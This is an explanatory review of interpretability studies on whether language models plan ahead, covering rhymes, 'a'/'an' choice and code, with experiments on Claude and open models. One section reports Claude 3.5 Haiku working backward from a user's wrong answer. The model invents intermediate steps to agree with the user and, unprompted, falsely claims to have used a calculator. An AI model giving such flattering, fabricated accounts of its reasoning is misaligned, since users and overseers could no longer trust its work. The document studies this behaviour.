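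To check this, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline and let the model continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". In the fixed-line test, the same suppression produced "like a starving habit", which hardly makes sense. When the model could choose the words before the rhyme, it avoided the simile and wrote a phrase that suits "habit".

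Injecting "green" also shows, on a larger scale, that the model reaches a word much more easily when it can prepare for it. After "like a starving", the three "green" endings in the table add up to only 41%, and two of them need an extra word to fit the grammar. When the model could write the whole line, 73% of its lines ended in "green", even though the researchers injected the feature at a third of the strength. The lines included "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green" and "freeing it from the garden's green".

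The injected "green" feature can influence what a line is about without fixing its last word, which may account for some of that effect. Lines that ended in other words also mentioned the colour, as in "delighted by its orange-green sheen". Suppression seems more specific to the ending. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model could still use the word earlier in the line, as in "The rabbit knew he really craved it".

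In the samples, the plan also seems to control the last word less strictly than the single couplet suggests. Without any intervention, only 22% of lines ended in "rabbit", and 34% ended in "it", which was not one of the two planned words in the graph. Suppressing both planned words barely changed the share of lines ending in "it", so the model probably reaches that ending in another way. Anthropic's statement that removing "rabbit" gives a new line ending in "habit" describes one completion. Across the 500 samples, removing "rabbit" lowered the share of lines ending in "habit" from 34% to 26% and raised the share ending in "it".

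### Twenty-five other poems

To test whether a word injected at the newline can control other poems too, Lindsey and colleagues tried "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature may sometimes represent the animal rather than the exact word.

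None of these endings rhymes with its first line. The model ended on the injected word instead of a rhyme, and in most of the printed examples it built a sensible line around the injected word. But the 70% measures how often the model follows a word that researchers injected, not how often it chooses an ending in advance by itself.

The evidence is weaker on whether the model always plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. Both are plausible, so we can't tell from an attribution graph without a planned word whether the model improvised that line.

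### Working backward from a user's answer

The same paper describes a case in which the goal comes from the user. The user asks for floor(5 cos(23423)), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and says they worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. It writes that cos(23423) is about 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 = 4, and that the user is right. The cosine is about 0.755, so the product is about 3.78 and the correct answer is 3.

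The written steps run from the cosine to the answer, but the attribution graph runs the other way. Features for the user's 4 combine with features for dividing by 5 to activate a feature for "4 / 5 = 0.8", which promotes the digit 8. The model has already written that it will multiply the cosine by 5, and it picks the cosine that will make this multiplication come out at 4:

$$5x = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 4/5 = 0.8$$

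Lindsey and colleagues stopped the text just after "0." and suppressed each of the five groups of features in turn. Without suppression, the model gave the digit 8 a probability of 67%. In every test, another digit replaced 8 as the most likely, and in three of the five it was 4, as in the user's answer.

Honest estimation can't fully explain why the model gave the cosine as 0.8, even though the true value, 0.755, rounds to 0.8, because the model's figure changed with the answer the user suggested. When the user claimed to have got 1, 2 or 3, the model gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and agreed with the user each time. With no suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave the cosine as −0.8939.

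For comparison, the researchers replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute. The graph now led from 64 to its square root, 8. The model reached 4 whatever answer the user suggested, though when the suggestion was wrong, it sometimes wrote, oddly, that its first calculation had been incorrect.

In the arithmetic case, a number needed later determines a number written earlier, much as the rhyme word shapes the line in the couplet. But here the user supplies the goal, so the model doesn't have to come up with it. The graph doesn't show why the model attends to the user's answer, because the method treats attention as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues add that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about the mechanism before they looked.

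### How far one model and a few poems can go

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs. One well-tested couplet is good evidence that a language model can choose an ending and write towards it, and the evidence is somewhat stronger because the researchers expected the opposite. A few selected successes can't establish how often the model does this, or whether it does so in stories, code or ordinary conversation.

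The same model doesn't represent every word before writing it. In another of the paper's examples, a user gives the phrase "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and asks the model to put the first letters together. The model writes "BOMB", but the graph has no feature for the whole word leading to this output. Separate groups of features each promote one or two letters, and their effects add up only in the output. The model has roughly a 10% chance of getting the end wrong, with something like "BOMH" or "BOMBO". This is much closer to improvisation than the couplet is, even though the word has only four letters.

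Outside researchers can't repeat the tracing on Haiku because the model and its transcoder are private. Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the position result from end to end. In small open models, Jacopin found no plan at the newline, but *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the newline changes the rhyme in two larger open models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

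## Does the noun a model is about to write decide whether it writes "a" or "an"?

Whether "a" or "an" is correct depends on the next word, but a language model has to write the article first. When it writes "an accountant", it may already have a representation of "accountant" that leads it to choose "an". Or it may write "an" for some other reason and then pick a noun that fits. Choosing the article to fit the noun would be about the smallest plan possible, since it involves only one word beyond the one being written. It is also much easier to test than planning in a couplet, because there are only two options and the noun rules one out.

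### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen ran this test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using 458 descriptions of professions and everyday things. One prompt was "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The first sentence shows the model that it should answer with an article and a noun. Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, continues with "an".

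In the attribution graph for this prompt, features for accountants and accounting are active at the final "is", although neither word is in the text. They activate features that promote "accountant" or its first letters, "acc". Those in turn activate "say an" features, which raise the score for "an". As with "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "accountant" features seem to be the ones the model ordinarily uses for that word.

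If the graph is right, the model is planning in both directions: forward to "accountant" and backward to "an".

### Knowing the noun and still writing "a"

Hanna and Ameisen gave the same prompts to Qwen-3 models of five sizes. Since 353 of the 458 nouns take "a", a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. Every model wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The differences were in the cases that called for "an":

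| Model size (parameters) | How often it wrote "an" when it should | Features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, more often at 8 billion | Many when it was right, far fewer when it was wrong |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many in both cases |

When given the correct article, most models usually wrote the expected noun, so the small models' mistakes with articles didn't come from not knowing the nouns. A second task, with 360 prompts, shows this more clearly. Given "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", a model should write "is" and then "1". Models below 8 billion parameters mostly wrote "are", while the larger ones always wrote "is" when it was correct. Every model gave the right number after the correct verb. The small ones gave it even after the wrong verb, producing sentences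 like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb.

Training matters as well as size. The base versions of these models, which weren't trained to follow instructions, were slightly better at "an" and much worse at "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest this is because the article task resembles ordinary text, while instruction training includes a lot of arithmetic. Short-range planning therefore seems to develop separately for each task, rather than at a general threshold of 14 billion parameters.

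### Switching the noun off and turning it up

To test the graphs, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the prompt's last token and either promoted the expected noun or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero where the model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

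As expected, zeroing the features made the models less likely to write "an", and multiplying them made "an" much more likely in cases where the models had failed. Multiplying randomly chosen active features didn't help. But neither zeroing nor multiplying the original features made much difference when the right article was "a".

The likely reason is that "a" is the default. Suppose a model's score for "a" starts 4 points above its score for "an", and that planning features can shift the balance by 6 points either way. If these are the only two options, the probability of "an" is

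$$p(\text{an}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ is the score for "an" minus the score for "a". For "accountant", $m$ is −4 + 6 = 2, so "an" has a probability of 88%. With the planning features off, it drops to 2%. For "biologist", $m$ is −4 − 6 = −10, so "a" is almost certain, and with the features off it still has a probability of 98%. Equally strong features therefore matter a great deal for one noun and hardly at all for the other. It also means that a correct "a" is very weak evidence of planning.

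Most of the planning features' effect on the choice between "a" and "an" passes through later features, as the graph shows. Hanna and Ameisen tested how much of the effect is direct. The word "accountant" often follows "an", so the vector that an "accountant" feature writes might raise the score for "an" without a "say an" step in between. They changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, which leaves only the direct effect on the output. Zeroing the planning features then did less damage than when other features could change, and multiplying them by five did harm as often as it helped.

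They also steered the planning features in the middle of unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence that the features don't promote the article directly, and it suggests that the backward step depends on a context that already calls for an article.

The researchers call the circuits in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models "nascent". These models have planning features, and amplifying these features produces "an", so the later part of the circuit must work at least partly. The models often fail because too few planning features become active. In the example above, features that shifted the balance by only 1.5 points would leave "an" at 8%, but multiplying them by five would raise it to 97%.

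### Could "an accountant" be one long word?

One objection is that the model might store "an accountant" as a single unit that takes several tokens to write. Writing "an" would then just be starting that unit, as writing "acc" would be starting the word "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same pattern appears with "there is 1 dog left", and that a model is much less likely to store "is 1" as a unit. This is a reasonable answer, but it concerns another task and doesn't show how the model stores "an accountant".

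Better evidence comes from invented words, which can't be part of any stored phrase. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied three models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters. They first found a direction in the models' token vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest, using only words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". The direction correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions across the three models, including "hour" and "university", so it tracks sound and not just spelling.

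Kim and Lee then made 500 artificial tokens that statistically resembled real words, and varied only how far each pointed along this direction. They put the tokens into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …" and had the models translate it. As a token moved from the consonant side to the vowel side, the models' preferred article changed from "a" to "an", although the preference for "a" was stronger. The models must have a general rule that works for new words. But this experiment doesn't show planning, because the artificial token was already in the prompt.

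Using Wikipedia text, the researchers trained a linear map that takes the model's state just before an article and predicts its state one token later. In late layers, the top five words decoded from this prediction included the actual next word about 90% of the time, far more often than in the same test at random positions. They then used the map to find the sound direction in the earlier state. Setting only this direction to the value typical of the other article changed the model's choice of article in up to 84–90% of cases, depending on the model.

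These models are smaller than the Qwen model that reliably wrote "an", but the results don't conflict. Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model correctly predicted both the article and the word after it. Their experiment therefore shows that a small model can choose an article based on the word it predicts will come next, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. They also didn't trace the circuit that makes the choice.

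### Weaker evidence in Spanish

In Spanish, the article depends on the noun's gender. "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is") should lead to "el pulpo" ("the octopus"). On 411 prompts like this, no Qwen model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and changing the planning features had little effect. There were few such features, and they often responded to the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender.

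Hanna and Ameisen think this may be because Qwen is weak in languages other than English and Chinese. They got better results with Chinese measure words, which work like "head" in "four head of cattle". Replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the second noun's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. However, they had only ten sentences to combine. In an Italian and a French model, Kim and Lee found the same kind of forecasting as in English, though they tested articles that depend on sound, not gender.

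### Changing the answer at the question mark

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested the use of "a" and "an" in a wider range of models, 23 open ones with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. If a model already represents its answer by the end of the question, changing its internal state at that point should change both the noun and the article before it.

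The researchers averaged each model's internal state over 13 questions about whales, subtracted the average over 13 questions about elephants, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They then added this vector at a single token near the end of a new question about elephants. The models then answered "whale" more often, and wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

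The vector changed the noun most clearly for neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either animal could answer. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other noun produced it far less often than asking a question that suggested it. Maar and colleagues suggest that the planned answer is spread over several tokens and layers, so changing it at one place leaves much of it intact.

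A vector made this way contains everything that differs between the two sets of questions. That could include a preference for "a" or "an" that the model has already computed, so the vector could change the article without changing the planned noun. The model might then write a different noun only because the planned one doesn't fit the new article.

Maar and colleagues checked for this in a small experiment on Gemma3 27B, with questions whose answer was either "is 1" or "are 3". One question says there were 7 keys and 4 were lost. Steering towards 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers put "is" into the prompt instead, the model never wrote "1", so the change in verb can't explain why the number changed.

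However, this question was unusually favourable. Across the ten test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" and "1" only about 9% of the time each. In the other direction, it changed "is" to "are" in 53% of answers but never changed the number to 3. At least in that direction, the vector seems to affect the verb without replacing the planned number. The experiment supports planning for some questions, but shows that a change of verb or article isn't enough to establish planning.

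### Searching for plans in computer code

In these tests the researchers know in advance which word the model might be planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted a method that could find plans for any later token. They count a feature as a planning feature if it meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** the feature's output vector strongly promotes a token that the model writes later.
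- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature early on changes the next token and at least one token between that and the later one, and the later token no longer appears.

They applied this to Gemma-2-2B on 60 short Python tasks that its instruction-trained version could solve. In one task, the model has to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After the list's name it writes a comma, because it still has to specify what to sort by. A feature that promotes "1" is already active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program no longer sorted by the second element.

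The method found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11. The other 36 were inconclusive, some because the later token was already in the prompt and others because suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense. The same model showed no sign of planning in the "grab it" couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned.

Instruction training seems to improve planning in this model but not to create it. The base version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for the correct formula and for a wrong one that contained a minus sign. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula.

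The two criteria are easier to meet than they may seem. If a feature matters for the next token, suppressing it can change the rest of the program, and a later "1" may disappear as a side effect. Nainani and colleagues also found features that met both criteria even though only one of the features' ten most promoted tokens was related to the task. Swapping in a different plan and getting the matching program would be stronger evidence, as it was when researchers injected "green" into Claude's poems.

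### How far ahead the information reaches

Other studies measure how well a model's internal states predict its later output, which is weaker evidence of planning than an intervention can provide. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a short story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals would appear. But when they replaced everything the model had computed at that token with the values from another prompt, the other prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) likewise concluded that small models mostly compute what they need for the next token, and that some of this happens to be useful later.

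With that caution, the amount of information can still show how different tasks compare. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers on several tasks and compressed their internal states into a limited set of codes. They then measured the mutual information between the code $A$ for everything computed before the answer and the code $B$ for the state that determines a later token:

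$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if knowing one code reveals nothing about the other. If each code has two equally likely values and they always match, it is 1 bit.

When the model continued sentences in an artificial grammar, the information dropped to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. It didn't fade in the same way in another task, where the model was given a list of connections between numbered points and had to find a route from point 1 to point 2. On routes with two points in between, the early states contained more information about the second of these points than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but they also note that the last step is less uncertain.

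Each of these puzzles had two correct routes and a decoy. On shorter routes, the model's states before the answer contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it didn't take as about the decoy. On longer routes, where the model was right only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use these figures only for comparison, not as a direct measure of planning. The model may have represented both correct routes, but nobody tested whether changing those representations would make it switch routes.

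## Do other language models plan their rhymes?

Researchers who looked in open models for the kind of planning that Claude 3.5 Haiku shows in its couplets have reached conclusions that seem to contradict one another. *What's the plan?* reports planning in all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, the smallest of which has 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often pick a rhyme in advance but hardly prepare for it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models and found only one that relies on the newline, the token where Claude seems to keep its plan. In April, Jacopin (2026) reported a "planning site" in two small models in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, then corrected the claim in July. In September, Jacopin reported finding no plan at the newline in four small models in *Planning or Improvisation?*.

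These studies address two separate questions: where a model stores the rhyme, and whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it.

| Study | Models | Method | Position tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, 1–32 billion parameters | Steering; choosing the last word again without the first line | Last word of the first line; newline | Last word works in all, newline clearly in two sizes of Gemma; lines prepare for the rhyme in all |
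| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6–14 billion | Steering transcoder features | End of the first line | Rhyme changes about 40% of the time at best; little preparation beyond short phrases |
| Ma and Rui | 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, 0.6–70 billion | Probes; activation patching | Last word of the first line; newline | Newline controls the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B; preparation not tested |
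| Jacopin, April, corrected in July | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Steering transcoder features | Every token of the prompt | Effect only at the final token, just before the rhyme |
| Jacopin, September | Four models, 0.6–2.6 billion | Steering transcoder features; patching in Gemma 2 2B | Every token; newline with a whole line still to write | No plan found at the newline |

### Steering from the end of the first line

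Maar and colleagues collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night". To steer a model from one family to another, they used the same kind of difference vector as in their whale and elephant questions, averaged over 85 lines from each family. They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of a new first line or the newline after it, and sampled the second line 50 times for each of 20 test lines.

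For example, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When it was steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct one without steering. The main exceptions, the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, rhymed poorly even without steering.

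This result alone doesn't show that the model plans. Steering at the last word of the first line usually worked best in early layers, where a token's state still mostly reflects which word it is. Changing the state there is much like changing the word, so the model continues as if the line had ended in "light" instead of "wing". An improvising model would respond in the same way, because it also looks back at the end of the first line when it needs a rhyme. Distinguishing planning from improvising requires examining the words between the end of the first line and the rhyme.

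### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the first line. In one couplet, a line ending in "brick" led to "And stood for years, enduring every trick". For this couplet, they would give the model only "And stood for years, enduring every" and have it generate the last word again. There is now no rhyme to match, so if the model still tends to produce words like "trick", the earlier words in that line must make them likely.

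All 23 models picked words from the right rhyme family more often than chance, with chance estimated from how often the other families came up. Steered lines led to the new rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines led to theirs.

The topic of the poem might explain part of this. A first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about the moon, which may well end in "light" even if the model ignores the rhyme. The steering results make this explanation less likely, because steering changes the rhyme while the first line stays the same. But a vector averaged over lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" may capture some of the words' meaning as well as their sound. The researchers replaced training lines when too many ended in the same word, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

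Hanna and Ameisen used a different test and got a mostly negative result. They gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines on 43 topics and had them write the second lines. After "Whispers of wind through the emerald trees," the 4-billion-parameter model wrote "Singing the hush of a summer breeze," while the smallest model wrote "The moonlight dances on the water's edge," which doesn't rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme.

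These models seem to represent a rhyme as separate sounds. For "stayed", one feature stands for the vowel and another for the final "d". At the end of the first line, the researchers multiplied the activity of such features by −3 and added the features from a couplet with another rhyme at 7 times their normal activity. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. This steering also changed the words before the rhyme, and in these two models it did so by more than random sampling did.

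Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether steering had made the second line a better lead-up to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and had the model finish each line while they kept steering towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often from it, but it did so about equally often from both lines. When they stopped steering, the model finished the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

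The two tests can give different results for the same lines, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, without the first line, the model completes the original second line with an "-ight" word 3% of the time and the steered one 15% of the time. That would count as preparation in the first test. Now suppose that steering works in 40% of couplets, where the model writes an "-ight" word whichever second line it is finishing, and fails in the rest, where the model follows the first line's own rhyme. Both second lines would then score 40% in the second test. Direct information about the rhyme can therefore hide the smaller influence of the words leading up to it.

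So the negative result is stronger evidence against strong preparation than against weak preparation. The researchers also judged that their automatic search for rhyme features was fairly precise but missed many, so steering may have changed only part of what the model stored. The positive result in *What's the plan?* shows that the line carries some information about its rhyme, but not that the model represented the rhyme from the first word.

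### Planning a phrase instead of a line

Both results are consistent with preparation that starts late in the line. In the Qwen-3 circuits, there is usually little sign of the rhyme at the start of the second line, and rhyme features become active only near its end. Hanna and Ameisen found a few couplets where a feature for a specific word is active in advance. For example, a "say night" feature is already active before the model writes "in the night". This could be a plan that covers a phrase of three or four words.

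To test whether such features can make a model prepare for a word, the researchers amplified them in the middle of unrelated children's stories. Without amplification, a girl in one story "saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" feature amplified, she "saw a cat in the night". Amplifying a "dream" feature produced phrases like "had a recurring dream". In both cases, the model wrote words that led naturally to the target word instead of just inserting it.

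They counted a success only if the model wrote the target word, the text stayed coherent and the words before the target had changed to suit it. Even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three conditions in only 10% of cases. Larger models did better, but the results depended on the steering strength, and people had to judge whether the context had adapted. Since these features also appear in only a small minority of couplets, the results are tentative evidence of an ability that these models rarely use.

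Phrase-level planning could also explain much of the positive result from the test in which the model chooses the last word again. That test removes only one word, so a phrase such as "bathed in a golden" remains and makes "light" likely by itself. A model that improvised until three or four words from the end would still pass. Maar and colleagues found that steering can change the model's preferred next word much earlier. In one Gemma3 27B example, the most likely word after an opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all". But the Qwen-3 results show that an early change may be unrelated to making the rhyme easier to reach.

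### Rhyme information that the model doesn't use

The newline matters because it comes after the first line and before any word of the second. A model that keeps its rhyme there has moved the information from the last word of the first line. This looks more like storing a plan than looking back at that word would.

Ma and Rui first used probes to test whether the rhyme is already present at the newline. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 couplets to predict, from a model's state at one token, the rhyme word it would write, and tested them on 200 more. The probes predicted the rhyme word, which comes about eight tokens after the newline on average, far better than similar probes predicted words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. Those did no better than word frequencies alone.

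The next test compared the newline with the first token of the second line. If information about the rhyme built up as the text went on, the later token should do at least as well. In Gemma-3, the newline did better at every size, by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the newline had a clear advantage in the largest models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

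To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui turned to activation patching. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced its state at one token with the state from the same line ending in "fear". A successful patch made the model continue with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line took the other line's rhyme when they replaced every layer at once:

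| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the newline. Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time shows that the last word controls the rhyme in early layers. Around layer 30, patching the last word stops working and patching the newline starts to work, with success peaking at 63% at layer 33. By then, a few attention heads have copied the rhyme from the last word to the newline. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across them, so the exact figure is uncertain. But steering vectors, tested on a larger set of lines, showed the same switch from the last word to the newline in Gemma-3-27B, and not in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

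For the other models, the simplest explanation of the gap between probes and patching is that the newline attends to the last word and picks up information about it that later tokens don't use. In two of the three families, changing this information in the largest model has almost no effect, although the probes alone would suggest that the largest model in every family stores its plan at the newline.

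A failed patch doesn't prove that the newline's copy is useless, though. The last word still has its original rhyme, and the model may use that copy when the two disagree. One way to check is to block attention to one of the tokens. Maar and colleagues did this in Gemma3 27B, which could still rhyme when either token was blocked, but not when both were. The same test in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B would show whether their newline can serve as a backup.

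Both groups found that Gemma3 27B can be steered from the newline. Maar and colleagues found the same for Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Gemma2 9B has a sparse autoencoder feature that fires on words rhyming with "night". The feature also fires on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not on the newline after the second, when the rhyme is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fire at the newline, which is consistent with the failure of newline steering in that model.

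Size alone can't explain which models use the newline, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma does and a 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't. The way a model splits text into tokens can't explain it either. Gemma treats a comma and a newline as two tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama merge them into one, but the smaller Gemma-3 models split them as the 27-billion-parameter one does and don't use the newline. Ma and Rui don't identify the cause.

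### No plan at the newline in small models

In an April paper, Jacopin tried to repeat the Claude experiment in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt was a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose fourth stops before its last word, at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed transcoder features for words like "out" and injected one for "around", repeating this at each token. Doing this at the final token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.46, while doing it at any other token hardly changed the probability.

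As in Claude, steering works at only one position, but here that position is the token just before the rhyme. Steering there would also affect a model that improvises its rhymes. In the July correction, Jacopin stopped calling this token a planning site and reported that the same intervention at the newline has no effect on the rhyme.

The September paper tests that negative claim much more thoroughly, on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two small Qwen3 models, with six open transcoders. Of 444 tests that each paired a poem with a word to inject, 247 showed a clear effect, which was always largest at the final token. Injecting random features there also made the words those features promote more likely, though by far less, so the location of the largest effect is weak evidence about rhyming in particular.

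In such tests, the model has nothing to plan, because the prompt ends one word before the rhyme. So Jacopin cut the poems off after the third line, steered the models at the newline there, and let them write the whole fourth line. Across four combinations of model and transcoder, this produced 8,640 lines, including unsteered ones for comparison.

The steering strongly affected the first word of the line rather than the last. In one Gemma combination, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word, as in "Around the town, she went about", which still ends in the poem's own rhyme. Lines ending in the injected rhyme became slightly more common, 38 out of 720 compared with 21 without steering, but only because some repeated the injected word. Among lines that didn't contain that word, the number ending in the injected rhyme fell from 17 to 0.

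The choice of features probably explains this. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote in the output, so injecting one at the newline pushes the model to write that word next. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude's features by tracing back from a rhyme the model had produced. Steering with output features can't reveal a plan that the model stores in another form.

The last experiment avoids this problem by using no features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that, up to the newline, differed only in the last word of the third line, and replaced the newline's state in one poem with its state in the other at every layer. Gemma 2 2B then wrote 1,260 lines, of which 11 had the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without patching. The model used the poem's own rhyme in only 28–30% of lines, with or without the patch, so even if the newline fully controlled the rhyme, the patch might have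 changed only a few hundred lines. But 11 is far fewer than that, and Jacopin estimates that the experiment could have detected an effect in as few as 1.4% of lines.

The newline states in the two poems differed slightly, so the token contains some information about the word before it, but changing that information had no detectable effect on the rhyme. Ma and Rui found the same in the smallest models of three families, and newline steering was also weak in most of the models in *What's the plan?*. We can't conclude much about larger models from these results, and Jacopin describes the result as "not recovered" rather than as a refutation of the Claude finding.

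### Why did steering fail in Gemma 2 2B?

Jacopin's results still seem to contradict those of Maar and colleagues on one point. Before turning to transcoders, Jacopin tried six other methods of changing the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and all six failed completely. One used differences between average states, much like the vectors of Maar and colleagues, and had no success in 2,520 attempts. Jacopin concluded that methods that work directly on the residual stream can't detect rhyme planning. Yet Maar and colleagues used their simple vectors to change the rhyme in all 23 models they studied.

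Maar and colleagues steered the model earlier than Jacopin did. They changed its state at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second. Jacopin steered at the supposed planning site, which the July correction identifies as the final token of the prompt. By then the second line already reads "And found a hidden passage", and so few words can follow that the model can no longer write a line that suits the new rhyme.

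They also counted success differently. Maar and colleagues accepted any word from the new rhyme family at the end of the line. Jacopin required one particular word to become the model's most likely next token, although that word typically started about 25 points behind in score. The relative probability of two words depends on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{p(\text{target})}{p(\text{top word})} = e^{\,s_{\text{target}} - s_{\text{top}}}$$

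If steering closes 20 of the 25 points, the ratio of the target's probability to the top word's rises almost 500 million-fold. The target is still only $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, as likely as the top word, so the attempt counts as a failure. In one of the failed methods, patching lowered the original top word's score by nearly 10 points, a large effect, but didn't bring the target to the top.

Jacopin attributes the failures partly to this overly strict measure and partly to the lack of any step to suppress the original rhyme. The second reason is less convincing for the difference vectors, which already subtract the average for the original rhyme. It also can't explain why patching failed, because patching replaces the original state entirely.

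The failures therefore don't show that Gemma 2 2B stores rhymes in a special way that vectors can't change. Interventions can change the rhymes of other small models when they are made earlier and any rhyme counts as a success. Ma and Rui changed the rhyme in 59% of completions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by patching the last word of the first line.

Jacopin later tried to repeat the vector experiment from *What's the plan?* on three models, with mixed results. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering halved how often the model rhymed, but in Gemma 2 2B it made rhymes more common. Jacopin applied the vectors about 80% of the way through each network, whereas the original study searched for the best layer and usually found it much earlier. The mixed results may just mean that Jacopin applied the vectors too late. Jacopin also objects that a multiplier of 1.5 means a much larger push in some models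 than in others. But the vector's length reflects how far apart the two rhyme families are in that model, so a fixed multiplier is reasonable for comparing models.

### A stored sound or a stored word?

The studies also differ in what they treat as a plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude for particular words, "rabbit" and "habit". Most of the successful experiments on open models changed only the rhyme family, and the Qwen-3 features that Hanna and Ameisen used represent single sounds.

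Maar and colleagues tested whether they could control the exact word. They gave two models a first line ending in "tight" and steered at the newline towards either "night" or "light". Since both words rhyme with "tight", a vector that carried only the sound would not favour one over the other. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suspect that planning for particular words appears only in larger models, but they computed the vectors from only a handful of lines and report a single test line.

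If so, that would help explain why these models prepare so little. A model that has stored only "-ight" can't yet lead up to "a golden light", "a long night" or "a hard fight", because each needs different words before it. It would have to choose the word first, and the short phrases in Qwen-3 suggest that this often happens only near the end of the line.

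## How does a stored rhyme reach the words that follow?

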